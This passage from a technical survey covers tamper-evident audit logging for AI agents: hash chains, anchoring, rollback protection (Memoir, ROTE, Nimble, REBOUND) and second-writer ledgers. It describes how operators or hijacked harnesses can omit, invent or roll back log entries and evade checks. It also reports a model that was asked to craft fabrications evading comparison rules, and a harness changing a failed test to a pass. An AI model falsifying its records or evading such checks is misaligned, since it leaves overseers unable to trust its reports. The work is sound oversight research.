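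Anchoring after a fixed number of entries instead of a fixed time also limits how many entries are exposed, but not how long they stay exposed. If a harness anchors after every 100 entries, the last 30 entries on a Friday could stay exposed until Monday. The harness can avoid this by anchoring when it reaches either an entry limit or a time limit, whichever comes first.

### Tests of Agent Flight Recorder

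Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured how much each of these layers adds. Their program records what an agent proposed to do, which rules and people approved it, what ran and what changed. It links the entries in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree over every 100 of them. Write Mₜ for the root of the tth batch. The program combines it with the result for the previous batch,

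Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁)

and anchors Rₜ on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that no single party can change old records. Since each Rₜ depends on the one before it, an auditor can also tell if a whole batch is missing.

The researchers generated an artificial log of 10,000 events and tampered with it at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at the end. In a fork, the log splits into two versions after a shared beginning, which is how a split view starts. The table shows the number of positions, out of ten, where each version of the program detected the tampering.

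| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle batches | With outside anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Deleting an event | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Swapping events | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Forking the log | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

There were no false alarms. The chain missed edits to the last event and its deletion, because no later event contained its hash. The Merkle batches detected both because the program had already stored a root that covered the last event. Only the outside anchor exposed forks, since each branch of a fork is a valid log on its own.

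The middle columns make the chain and the batches look stronger than they are. The simulated attacker must not have recomputed the later hashes, because the chain would then have caught nothing. Somebody who controls the whole log can recompute both the chain and the local roots. Only the result in the last column applies to that attacker, and it covers only entries that the program had already anchored. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that detecting a shortened log after a takeover requires a copy on another machine.

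The protection adds little time or storage. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds (millionths of a second) and 512 bytes. Plain logging took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the protection added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. The paper's abstract mistakenly presents the totals as the added amounts. About one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds because the program then closed a batch and signed the anchor, though it could do this in the background. At 50 actions a minute, the log would grow by about 37 megabytes a day. A replay of 38 events from a real coding agent produced a similar pattern of time and storage use.

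Anchoring 100,000 events on a layer-2 network would cost about 2.30 dollars, with one anchor per 100 events. A layer-2 network bundles many transactions and settles them on a main blockchain. The researchers estimated the cost by measuring the computation that 100 anchors needed on a test network and applying assumed prices. On the main Ethereum blockchain, the same 1,000 anchors would cost 6,885 dollars. At the layer-2 price, the company with the payments agent would pay about 33 cents a day to anchor every ten minutes. Anchoring every minute would cost about 3.30 dollars a day and cut the exposed window to 50 entries.

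### Where to keep the anchor

A company doesn't need a blockchain to keep a log head out of its own reach. It can also send the head to a timestamp service, which signs the head together with the current time, or add it to a transparency log, a public Merkle tree like those for certificates. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare these options mainly by what the parties have to agree on before a dispute:

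| Anchor | Whom readers have to trust | What they must agree on beforehand | Cost per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest signed by the operator | Whoever holds the signing key | The key | Negligible |
| Timestamp service | The service | Which service to use | Low |
| Transparency log | The log's operator | Which log to use | Low |
| Public blockchain | The network as a whole | Nothing about who holds the anchor | Medium |

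A timestamp prevents a company from inventing a new history after a dispute begins, because the service won't sign a head with last month's date. But it doesn't prevent a split view. A company that prepared two logs from the start could have both heads timestamped every ten minutes. Publishing the heads in a transparency log makes this riskier for the company, because anyone who looks for its heads will find two instead of one.

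Agent Flight Recorder's blockchain program numbers the batches, and if two anchors claim the same number, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. This works only if everyone knows which account belongs to the log. Otherwise the company could anchor two logs from two accounts and show different logs to different auditors. So even with a blockchain, the company has to publish its account in advance.

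Blockchains have practical weaknesses too. Many layer-2 networks rely on a single operator to order transactions, and if it stops working, anchors arrive late and the exposed window grows. The company might also delay an anchor deliberately to get more time for changes, and outsiders will notice only if somebody watches the schedule. Because an anchor is only a hash, if the company loses or withholds the entries, an investigator can show that a log existed but can't read it.

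The researchers recommend a blockchain only for parties that have no neutral intermediary they both accept. Two firms with an agreed auditor may do better with a timestamp service or a transparency log, and the researchers consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. This advice seems sensible, but it rests on reasoning about trust, because they tested only the blockchain anchor. For most companies that run a payments agent, sending heads to their existing auditor is probably the easiest way to start.

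### The IETF draft

Auditors could check agents' logs more easily if all harnesses used the same format. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes one to the IETF. Each record contains the hash of the one before it:

prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N−1))))

JCS is a standard way of writing a record so that it always produces the same bytes. "Hex" means writing the hash as 64 digits and letters. Each hash is stored in the following record, so the newest record is unprotected until another is added. Agent Flight Recorder's tests revealed this gap at the end of a chain. Signatures can close it, but they are optional.

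The draft recommends, but does not require, storing a final hash for each session in a separate append-only system. It also recommends outside timestamps only for agents at its higher levels of trust. A company could therefore follow the format exactly and still be able to rewrite its whole log. The draft's security section claims that chaining makes any modification detectable, which is too strong for a company that holds every copy of its hashes itself.

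The proposal is far from being a standard. Sharif submitted the first version in March 2026 and a second on 19 August. The second version expires on 19 February 2027. Anyone can submit such a draft, and in June the IETF's page listed this one as an individual submission with no working group. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, separately asked for a session to prepare a working group on common audit records, which would let investigators trace an agent's action across several companies to the person who started it. The IETF declined the request on 6 July 2026.

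Other drafts focus more on who controls the log. In *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), the platform that operates the log signs the entries, so an agent can't forge its own audit trail without that platform's key. This doesn't stop a company that runs both the agent and the platform from forging entries. In another draft submitted to the IETF, an independent custodian holds the transparency log, and the company that operates the agent only issues the records. That company would need the custodian's help to rewrite an entry it had already handed over.

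## Keeping the log itself from being rolled back

An auditor who holds an anchor can detect that somebody has restored an old log, but only after comparing the log with the anchor. The harness needs to detect this sooner, because whenever it restarts, it reads the log from disk and appends new entries. If the disk holds an old copy, the harness will continue from that copy, and the log will still lack the entries written after the copy was made.

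### An old copy that passes every check

Suppose one disk holds the log, its head and the harness's signature on that head. At 09:03, when the log has two entries, an administrator copies all three. The agent pays Marlow Packaging at 09:04, and at 09:06 the administrator restores the copies. When the harness restarts, the shortened hash chain passes its check, and so does the signature, because the harness did sign h₂ at 09:03. Encrypting the log wouldn't help, because an old encrypted file still decrypts.

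Security researchers call this a rollback attack. *Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) describes the restored copy as "internally consistent and cryptographically sound". The paper distinguishes a rollback attack, in which the program that receives messages goes back to an earlier state, from a replay attack, in which somebody resends an old message.

The slides for *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) describe an attack on a bank account with a balance of 300. The attacker sends 100 to one person and 200 to another, then restarts the program with the first saved state. The balance is 300 again, so the attacker can send 100 to a third person, bringing the total sent to 400. The attacker can also run two copies of the program, sending payments to one and balance queries to the other.

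Restoring old state can also defeat limits on repeated attempts. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues, 2023) describes a backup service for the messaging app Signal that counts wrong guesses of a user's PIN. Anyone who could restore an earlier count could keep guessing. A payments agent with a daily spending limit has the same weakness if a restore also resets the day's total.

Many processors offer a trusted execution environment (TEE), which isolates a program and its memory from the rest of the machine, including the administrator. But the program has to save its data on an ordinary disk. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) points out that a TEE protects a program only while it runs. Once the power is off, somebody can replace the saved data with an older version without being detected.

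### A counter that only goes up

The harness can detect an old copy of the log if it keeps a small piece of data where a restore can't change it, such as the value of a monotonic counter. *CRISP* (2024) defines a monotonic counter as one that a program can increase but never decrease or reset.

Suppose the part of the harness that writes the log runs in a TEE. After each entry it increases the counter by one and saves the log head with the new value:

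Seal(h₄, 4)

To seal the pair here means to sign it with a key that only the protected program can use. When the program restarts, it compares the number x in the saved seal with the counter's value n, and continues only if

x = n

The administrator's copy from 09:03 contains Seal(h₂, 2), but the counter is at 4, so the program won't load it. To change the 2 to a 4, the administrator would need the key to make a new seal. If the key were in an ordinary file, the administrator could use it to do this, and the counter wouldn't prevent the rollback.

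Anchoring every ten minutes leaves entries written since the last anchor unprotected, while a counter can cover every entry as soon as the program writes it. But the counter stores only a number, so it can't restore entries 3 and 4. To check a log received by email against a counter in the company's server room, an auditor has to ask the protected program for the counter's current value and include a random number in the request. The signed answer must contain that random number, because otherwise the company could send a saved answer.

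Crashes make this simple scheme impractical. Suppose the program increases the counter to 5 and the machine loses power before it saves the fifth entry. The newest seal on disk still contains a 4, so the program will refuse every copy from then on, including the genuine one. Saving the entry first and increasing the counter afterwards avoids this, but an attacker could then repeatedly crash the machine between the two steps, collect several sealed versions of entry 5, and keep the most convenient one.

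### Memoir, ROTE, Ariadne and Nimble

Memoir solves the crash problem by remembering what the program was asked to do instead of how many times. It keeps a hash of all requests so far in protected memory:

summaryₙ = Hash(summaryₙ₋₁, rₙ)

Here rₙ is the nth request. Before each request, ordinary software saves the current state and the request to disk. If the machine crashes, that software returns both to the protected program, which hashes them together with the old summary. If the result matches the protected summary, this is the request that the crash interrupted, and the program can safely run it again. If an attacker supplies a different request, the hash won't match and the program will refuse to run it.

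This requires a program that always does the same thing with the same input. A language model often doesn't, but the program that writes the log can, provided each request includes the time of the entry.

Memoir also relied on slow hardware that wore out, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many computers. The specification required TPMs to support only one counter increase every five seconds, and Parno and colleagues expected the chip's protected memory to last about 100,000 writes. An agent that takes 50 actions a minute would use those up in about 33 hours. A faster version of Memoir writes to this memory only twice each time the machine starts and keeps the running summary in a register that clears at shutdown. It needs a backup power supply so that it has time to save the summary when the power fails.

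Intel's first processors with TEEs had their own counters. According to Matetic and colleagues, incrementing a counter took 80 to 250 milliseconds, and the memory wore out after about 1.05 million writes. A log that incremented the counter for every action would reach that limit in two weeks at 50 actions a minute. Reinstalling Intel's software or removing a battery deleted all the counters. A log program that responded by starting a new counter would accept whatever copy of the log the attacker supplied. Intel states that its Linux development kit lacks the counter functions, and that some cloud providers use a TPM instead.

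ROTE therefore stores the counter on other machines. When a program saves a new state, it sends its new counter value to a group of machines, which store the value and confirm it. After a restart, the program asks them for the value and refuses any saved state with a lower one. The group needs

n = f + 2u + 1

machines, where f is the number that an attacker may control and u is the number that may be unreachable. If one machine may be dishonest and another may be switched off, the group needs four. The program then waits for three confirmations when it saves and three answers when it recovers. Any two sets of three out of four have at least two machines in common, and at most one of those is dishonest, so at least one honest machine will report the latest value.

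On a fast local network, ROTE adds only 1 to 2 milliseconds to each update. Matetic and colleagues claim that an attacker can defeat it only by resetting every participating machine to its initial state. A company that owns all the machines could do that, so an auditor would want someone else to own some of them.

Ariadne, which Strackx and Piessens published in 2016, instead reduces wear by changing only one bit of permanent memory per update, the theoretical minimum. An ordinary binary counter changes three bits when it goes from 3 (011) to 4 (100). Ariadne also guarantees that once a program has accepted an input, it either continues with that input or never advances. This prevents an attacker from submitting one log entry, crashing the machine and submitting a different entry in its place.

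Nimble offers rollback detection as a cloud service. It keeps the entries in ordinary storage and gives the newest link of the hash chain to several small programs called endorsers, which run in TEEs on different machines. An endorser has commands for adding an entry and for reporting the latest one, but none for returning to an earlier one. To read the log, an application sends the endorsers a random number, and a majority of them must sign that number and the latest entry. If the signatures don't match what the storage returned, the application stops with the error "rollback detected". The endorsers keep their data only in memory, so if a majority of them crash, the service must either stop or risk accepting an old log.

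Angel and colleagues spent three person-months adding Nimble to Hadoop's file system, which companies use to store very large data sets. To save time, they updated Nimble only once every 100 operations. A busy file system performs 100 operations in a fraction of a second, so the unprotected period is short. A payments agent that takes 50 actions a minute would take two minutes to perform 100, so it should update Nimble after every action.

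### Why legitimate rollbacks fail too

All of these systems accept only the latest saved state, no matter who restored an older one or why. If a manager restores the accounts to 09:03 because the agent has corrupted them, the program won't start, just as it wouldn't after an attack.

The company can get around this test by loading the old accounts and saving them as a new state. If the counter is at 4, the old contents become state 5 and pass. The system seals only a hash of the new contents. It doesn't record that state 5 is a copy of state 2, or who requested or approved the change, so an auditor can't distinguish a rollback from any other update.

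Another option is to protect only the log with a counter, so that it obeys the prefix rule, and let people restore the accounts freely. This is much better than keeping both in one database, but *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a log that the application writes for itself, above a protected store, is not enough.

The list of old versions that people may restore can itself be rolled back. Suppose a company withdrew a faulty version of its supplier search in June. An attacker who controls the disk could show a manager the list from May, along with the seal and the files from May. These all match, so the manager restores the faulty version in good faith. Researchers have called this a second-order rollback attack. The latest seal doesn't expose it because it covers only the current files, not the decision to withdraw an old version.

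The application is the subject of the audit, so it shouldn't be the source of the evidence. It can omit entries, reorder them, or log the restore of one file when it restored three. The protected store underneath records which bytes changed but not what the change meant, so it can't be used to check the application's account. Most agents have this problem, since the harness usually writes the only record of the run. A counter would protect whatever the harness wrote, even if it was false.

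### How REBOUND works

Burke and colleagues propose REBOUND, in which the protected layer both carries out rollbacks and writes the log. They designed it for any cloud application that runs in a TEE, and their main example is software releases. The design does not depend on whether a person or an agent requests the rollback.

Every change goes through a reference monitor, a small trusted program that runs separately from the application. The monitor checks whether the requester may make the change, records it and seals the result. It maintains three append-only structures:

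| Structure | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Version catalogue (V) | A hash of every version of every file, and which version is current |
| Snapshot registry (S) | Names for sets of versions that belong together, such as a program and its settings |
| Audit log (L) | Each request and its outcome, with the reason and, optionally, the requester's verified identity |

Each structure is a Merkle tree, so it has a root that changes if anybody alters an old record. The monitor hashes the three roots together and seals the result with the counter value c:

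R = Hash(H_V, H_S, H_L)

Seal(R, c)

The structures and files can stay on an ordinary disk that an attacker controls, because the monitor checks everything it reads from them against the latest R. The joint root prevents an attacker from combining parts from different times. If an attacker supplied today's catalogue with the snapshot registry from May, the old registry would have a different root, and the three roots would no longer produce R.

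A rollback adds a new version instead of returning to the old one, much as a bookkeeper adds a reversing entry. Suppose the company manages the payments agent's supplier search with REBOUND. Version numbers are counter values, and A and B stand for the hashes of two different programs:

| Counter | Operation | New record in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Release a search that matches full names | Version 20, hash A |
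| 21 | Release a search that matches a single word | Version 21, hash B |
| 22 | Roll back to version 20 | Version 22, hash A, origin 20 |
| 23 | Withdraw version 21 | Version 21 is withdrawn |

Version 21 makes the agent pay the wrong Marlow, and a manager asks for a rollback to version 20. The monitor first writes the request in the audit log, with the manager's name, the reason and the current root. Next, it checks that the manager has the necessary approvals and that nobody has withdrawn version 20. Finally, it uses an inclusion proof to find the hash of version 20 under the current root, and checks that the stored program has that hash.

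Next, the monitor adds version 22, which has the same hash as version 20 and lists version 20 as its origin, and records the outcome in a second log entry. It computes the new R, seals it with the number 22 and saves the seal. It advances the hardware counter from 21 to 22 only after saving the seal, and this makes the rollback official. An auditor can later see that the company used the faulty search between counter values 21 and 22, and who replaced it.

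If the machine crashes before the counter advances, the rollback hasn't happened. The monitor then applies a rule from Ariadne and increases the counter by two, from 21 to 23. Any state an attacker had prepared for 22 by causing crashes is useless, because the counter has skipped that number.

### An attempt to restore a withdrawn version

Most systems withdraw an old version by deleting it. This removes the danger, but also the evidence, since an auditor can't tell whether the company withdrew the version or an attacker removed it. REBOUND instead adds a permanent mark, called a tombstone, with the time and the reason. The company can then delete the program to save space. The mark and the hash remain, so an auditor can still prove that version 21 existed and that somebody withdrew it.

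Suppose an attacker now hijacks an agent that has permission to request rollbacks, and the agent asks for version 21. The monitor finds the mark and refuses. An attacker who also controls the disk has three more options:

- Supplying an old catalogue without the mark fails because the old catalogue doesn't match the current R.
- Replacing all three structures and the seal with copies from before the withdrawal fails because the old seal contains 22 and the counter is at 23.
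- Writing the faulty program directly over the current one gives a file with the wrong hash, which anyone who checks it against R will reject. A computer that runs the program without checking will still pay the wrong supplier.

The mark applies to a version and not to its contents, so the same contents can remain available under another version number. If somebody with permission to release software submits the faulty program again as version 24, the published procedure doesn't compare it with withdrawn versions. REBOUND's history tool would show an auditor that the same hash first appeared as version 21, but only afterwards. Rollbacks also duplicate contents. Version 22 has the same contents as version 20, so if the company later finds a fault in version 20, it has to withdraw both. Withdrawing a named snapshot doesn't withdraw the versions in it either.

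Records of refused requests are also less protected than records of successful ones, because the monitor seals the log only when an operation is complete. Until a later operation seals the entry for a refused request, an attacker who controls the disk could remove it. A refused attempt to restore a faulty program may be especially important to an overseer, so it would be safer to seal refusals immediately.

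### What an authorised attacker can still do

Burke and colleagues also consider an attacker who has permission to use the monitor, such as a dishonest administrator or a hijacked client. This attacker can roll back a program that was working well or withdraw every good version of it. But according to the paper, such attackers "cannot hide or deny their actions", because the monitor writes the log entry and makes the change as one operation. An agent with this kind of undo could do a lot of damage, but it couldn't use the undo to erase the record of it.

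The claim about hiding is convincing for changes that go through the monitor, because an attacker would have to find two inputs with the same hash or forge a seal to hide one. The claim about denial depends on how the company manages its accounts. If the agent and three clerks share a login, the log proves that one of them asked for the rollback, but not which one.

The researchers' setup may let a rollback go unrecorded. In their example, a rollback job puts the old release back into service and then calls the monitor. If the job stops between these steps, by accident or on purpose, the old release runs without a log entry for the rollback. The monitor also checks for withdrawn versions too late to keep a faulty program out of service. A company should call the monitor first and allow the release to start only with its approval, though the company then needs a way to record releases that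 fail after approval.

### Tests with GitLab

Burke and colleagues tested REBOUND with GitLab, a service for building, testing and releasing software automatically. They used three programs: a ten-line sample, llama2.c (a small program for running language models, with about 3,000 lines) and the database SQLite (about 300,000 lines). Each release contained between 5 and 25 files or other items that had to change together, and they ran each test ten times.

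REBOUND added less than a second to building and releasing the two smaller programs. For SQLite, the total rose by less than 5%, from about 220 seconds to about 230. A rollback took about 20 seconds, including less than one second for REBOUND. This added time is small for a company that releases software a few times a day.

The delay would matter more to a busy agent. Updating one item took about 400 milliseconds with an empty history and between half a second and a second after 100 releases of 25 items. Burke and colleagues compare this with 40 milliseconds for Nimble, but the comparison is rough because Nimble's speed depends heavily on where it stores its entries. Angel and colleagues measured 30 to 40 milliseconds with a cloud database copied across regions, but less than 2.5 milliseconds with storage in memory. Nimble also does less, since it keeps a simple hash chain and can't search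 old versions efficiently. The delay limits how often the monitor can seal, and Burke and colleagues blame much of it on the software library they used for the Merkle trees.

At 50 actions a minute, an agent takes an action every 1.2 seconds, so a monitor that needs a second for each would barely keep up. The history would also grow quickly. An update of n items adds n + 2 records to the three structures. The largest history in the tests had 2,700 records, from 100 releases of 25 items:

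100 × (25 + 2) = 2,700

An agent that changes one item at a time adds three records per action, so it would reach 2,700 records after 900 actions, or 18 minutes. Delays grow more slowly than the history, and combining several actions into one update would help, but the tests provide little evidence about an agent that runs all week. The researchers expect such uses to need several monitors working together, which they leave to future work.

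Auditing was fast at this scale. The monitor took less than 13 milliseconds to look up a version and about 600 milliseconds to reconstruct one item's full history. When the researchers kept only the ten newest snapshots, each about 100 megabytes, the space used by files stopped growing and only the much smaller records continued to accumulate.

### The limits of REBOUND

REBOUND moves trust from the application to the monitor and the hardware. If a bug in the monitor lets a rollback through without logging it, the log will be incomplete but still pass every check. Its security analysis is informal and consists of written arguments that each attack would require breaking the hash function or the seal. Memoir and Nimble have machine-checked proofs of their core designs, which give more confidence in those designs, though not in every line of the program.

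The hardware matters most when the company itself is the suspect. Angel and colleagues note that current TEEs can't protect against somebody with physical access to the machine. This is acceptable for a company that rents a server and worries about the cloud provider's administrators, but less reassuring to a regulator if the company runs the agent, the monitor and the log on its own server. The company could also create a split view by running two monitors, each with a valid counter. The regulator would have to know in advance which monitor is the real one, or keep anchors as well.

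An attacker who controls the disk can still delete the audit log. The counter and the seal will show that something is missing, but not what it was. After a crash, the disk might contain several possible states, only states older than the counter, or none. The paper leaves the response to administrators. If they accept an older state to get the business running again, they have rolled back the log themselves, so someone outside the company's technical staff should know about the decision.

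Companies also have to change their applications to call the monitor. For GitLab this took about 70 lines of configuration for each of five kinds of job, but a program that changes its data in hundreds of places would need far more work. The monitor also covers only what the company passes to it. It can restore the supplier search that led to the $12,000 payment to Marlow Packaging, but it can't return the money, and the log will include the payment only if it passes through the monitor.

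Finally, the monitor will carry out any rollback that the company's policy permits, including a harmful one. Burke and colleagues suggest requiring two out of three people to approve a withdrawal and limiting how many withdrawals anyone can make in a given time. The same measures could apply to rollbacks. The reviewers for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy noted as a concern that the paper doesn't specify how to write such policies. The right limit for agents isn't obvious, because a repair agent may need to undo ten failed attempts in an hour, while a single rollback of the payment rules just before a large transfer could be enough for a theft.

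## Making sure every action reaches the log

Hash chains, anchors and counters protect entries already in the log, but they can't help if the harness omits an entry or writes a false one. Suppose the harness sends $12,000 to Marlow Packaging but logs a payment to Marlow Paper. It computes h₃ from the false entry, the auditor stores the resulting log head, and every later check passes because nobody has changed the log since.

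The formal model in *Auditable Agents* keeps integrity and completeness apart. An audit record has a list of k entries and an integrity mechanism σ, such as a signature. Each entry j covers some set φ(j) of the steps that the agent took. If X is the set of all its steps, the log can be complete only if

φ(1) ∪ φ(2) ∪ … ∪ φ(k) = X

The condition doesn't mention σ, so a log with a perfect signature can still lack any number of steps.

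Existing systems have this gap. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes software that signs and timestamps the record of each agent run and adds it to a Merkle log. In ten test scenarios, the software captured every expected model call and tool call. But it doesn't yet capture some other kinds of event, so its average completeness was only 0.652 when measured against all the kinds of evidence each scenario should have produced. Seyedkazemi Ardebili also acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect. A blockchain doesn't prevent this, because a compromised logging program could suppress a real message and anchor a harmless substitute (Brömme, 2026, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*).

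### Why a valid signature can't show that nothing is missing

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues prove that better signatures can't close this gap. They consider an auditor who tests a claim that every action of some kind met a policy. The auditor can reach three verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action broke the policy.
- **Supported:** the records demonstrably cover every action, and each one complied.
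- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names the missing one.

A rule for choosing the verdict is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. We can compare two possible histories of an agent that must get approval for its emails and had it for emails a and b but not for c.

| | Emails sent | Emails in the agent's log | Claim |
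|---|---|---|---|
| History 1 | a, b | a, b | True |
| History 2 | a, b, c | a, b | False |

The two logs are identical, and so are their hashes, signatures and anchored heads. A rule that uses only these must return the same verdict for both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in history 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in history 1, so the verdict must be "undecidable". The same argument works for a log of any length, since the agent could have committed one more violation and left it out. Therefore, no sound rule can support the claim using only the audited party's own records.

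The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, and that independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them. Under these assumptions, contradicting a claim is much easier than supporting it. For example, a record of one unapproved email contradicts the claim that the agent sent only approved emails, provided the list of approvals is complete. Supporting that claim requires an independent record that would have shown any violation. A mail gateway's record may not be enough, because it doesn't cover email that the agent can send by another route.

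### The March emails

Zhao and colleagues apply the verdicts to a made-up teaching example in which a firm claims that "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check this claim because it names no period, policy or records. They rewrite it to say that, for every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026, a signed-in person first approved a grant (a permission) naming the recipient and the attachment's hash.

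Three parties write the records. The agent keeps a log of what it sent, an authorization server keeps the grants, and a mail gateway lists the deliveries. The verdict depends on which of these records the auditor has and what they contain:

| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | Claim undecidable, because settings don't show what the agent sent |
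| Email 19: the server logged the approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and hash | This email complied |
| Email 23: the agent's chat interface logged a confirmation, but the server's complete list has no grant | Claim contradicted |
| Email 31: the agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour during a storage migration | Undecidable for this email |
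| Another email is in the gateway's list but not in the agent's signed log | Undecidable for this email |

Email 23 contradicts the claim despite the confirmation, because the agent's own interface wrote that confirmation. If such entries counted as approvals, an agent could approve its own emails. The auditor can't tell whether the last email contradicts the claim, because other people may use the same account. If the gateway had recorded which program sent it, the auditor could have settled the question.

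The rules give a dishonest firm a reason to lose records. If the firm had also lost the server's log for the time of email 23, for example by restoring the server from an old backup, the verdict would have changed from "contradicted" to "undecidable". Zhao and colleagues would have the auditor report the lost log as a separate failure, but that deters the firm only if the penalty is about as severe as the penalty for a violation.

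### What harnesses record

In *Hearsay*, Dai and colleagues looked in sixteen frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness, and found none. Three frameworks kept an append-only log, but the harness wrote it, and in one of them the harness also computed a checksum for it. The other thirteen kept no such log. Dai and colleagues used a language model to examine the frameworks and required it to cite a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no checkable record. The sample leaves out Claude Code, whose source code isn't public.

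They then added a hash chain to Aider, a coding harness, and modified Aider to write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a statement the model had never made, that all the tests had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

Unmodified harnesses also lose information. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends more, SWE-agent refuses them, asks for a single call, and saves neither the original reply nor its refusal. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the model made 412 tool calls, of which 37, spread across 19 runs, were missing from the saved records. SWE-agent had rejected 21 because they arrived together and 14 because they contained a setting it didn't accept. The researchers couldn't explain the other two.

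A refused call has no effect on the files, but an overseer would still want to know about it if it had been a command to delete the log. Most harnesses did better than SWE-agent. Of 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those were SWE-agent's.

### Whether a careful reader can tell

Dai and colleagues tested whether an overseer without a second record could notice that something is wrong by reading closely. They used 115 pairs of records, each made up of an original and a copy with one item removed, changed or added. They refined the alterations until a strong model that saw both records side by side couldn't reliably pick the altered one. Three models and a panel of twenty people then judged the records one at a time. Three people from the panel read each record and decided by majority.

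| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

Even Claude's low rate of false alarms would be a problem in an office where few records are false. If 10 records in 1,000 were false, a reader with Claude's rates would flag about 5 of them and about 50 accurate ones, so only about one flag in eleven would be right.

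Claude found omissions harder to notice than inventions. When asked directly whether Aider's records were faithful, it doubted 5 of 13 honest records and 7 of 14 with a missing reply, which is hardly a difference. It doubted all 14 that contained the invented statement about the tests, probably because the records showed no such test run. A missing entry is harder to detect because there is nothing to compare with the rest of the record.

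The records were useful, since the models identified the software fault that the agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of runs. But the models also overrated their evidence. The share of their own citations that they labelled corroborated was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than a mechanical check of who wrote each passage could justify.

### A second writer

Every harness has to call a model and act on its environment. Dai and colleagues placed recorders at both points, outside the harness. A proxy (a program that relays traffic) copied each request to the model and each reply, and another recorder logged every process that started and every file that changed. Together these formed a ledger that the harness couldn't write to. The researchers then compared the ledger with the harness's own record in both directions:

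omissions = items in the ledger but not in the record

inventions = items in the record but not in the ledger

An altered item can appear in both lists, since the original is missing from the record and the replacement is missing from the ledger.

The fairest test used 84 new runs of three harnesses with GPT-5.5, after the researchers had fixed all the rules for comparison. They altered copies of 66 records, and the checks caught 64: all 19 inventions, 16 of 17 changes and 29 of 30 omissions. The check for inventions and changes raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. The check for omissions correctly flagged 15 of them, because these SWE-agent records were missing tool calls.

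The clean result on the 84 runs depended on exceptions added after an earlier test. Harnesses legitimately write some text that never passes through the proxy, so the rules need exceptions for it. In the earlier test, on 115 clean records, the exceptions chosen beforehand left 37 false alarms, and the researchers cut this to one by adding more. The rules then worked nearly as well on two further harnesses, where they caught 52 of 56 alterations and the same check raised no false alarms on 56 clean records. A company with a different harness will probably need to add exceptions of its own.

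In the 84 runs, the checks missed one omission and one change. The change turned "failed" into "passed" in the last tool output of a run. The harness never sent that output back to the model, so the proxy had no copy. An agent's last action may well be a restore, in which case the proxy would have the model's request for the restore but not the result.

Recording only the model's traffic also fails if the harness gives the model false results. In another experiment, the researchers had a harness change a failed test result to a pass before showing it to the model, so both the harness's record and the proxy's copy contained the false result. The operating system had logged the exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure, and this revealed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred.

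Finally, they gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to add fabrications that the checks would miss. All 65 attempts with new text failed. But all 35 attempts that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record succeeded, because the rule checked only whether the ledger contained that sentence. A payments log has the same weakness. If Marlow Packaging sent one refund and the record lists it twice, both entries match the one refund on the bank's statement. The comparison has to match entries one to one. A stricter rule along these lines stopped all 50 attempts in the second round, though it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

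The ledger had to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked, but it took up 2.78 times as much space the way the researchers stored it. The proxy delayed each model call by about a millisecond. Storage and delay are therefore not strong reasons to do without a second writer. Control is a bigger problem, since a company that runs both the harness and the ledger could falsify both. The model's provider has its own copies of the calls, and all 708 copies from the 84 runs matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls.

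The tests covered coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so they provide little evidence about an agent that works for days. They still strongly support keeping a second record, because careful readers and a hash chain that worked as designed did not make up for the lack of one.

### Where to put the recorder

A company can place recorders at five points, and each leaves something out:

| Place | What it sees | What it misses | Who usually controls it |
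|---|---|---|---|
| In the harness | Prompts, tool calls, approvals, rewinds | What a script does once it starts, and anything the harness drops or misstates | The operator |
| Between harness and model | Every request and reply, including tool calls that the harness refuses | Whether an action took effect, and what the harness does without asking the model | The operator, though the provider may have copies |
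| At a tool gateway | The details of each tool call and the tool's answer | Actions that bypass the gateway, and false answers from a tool | The operator, ideally through a separate team |
| In the operating system | Processes, file changes and network connections | The reason for an action, and its effects on other machines | The machine's administrator |
| At the receiving service | Requests that arrive and what the service does with them | Local actions, and requests that never arrive | The service |

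Where a logger sits affects which actions it logs. When a user types "/rewind", the harness carries out the command itself, so a proxy between the harness and the model never receives it. The proxy logs only a shorter conversation in the next request, and an overseer has to work out why it is shorter.

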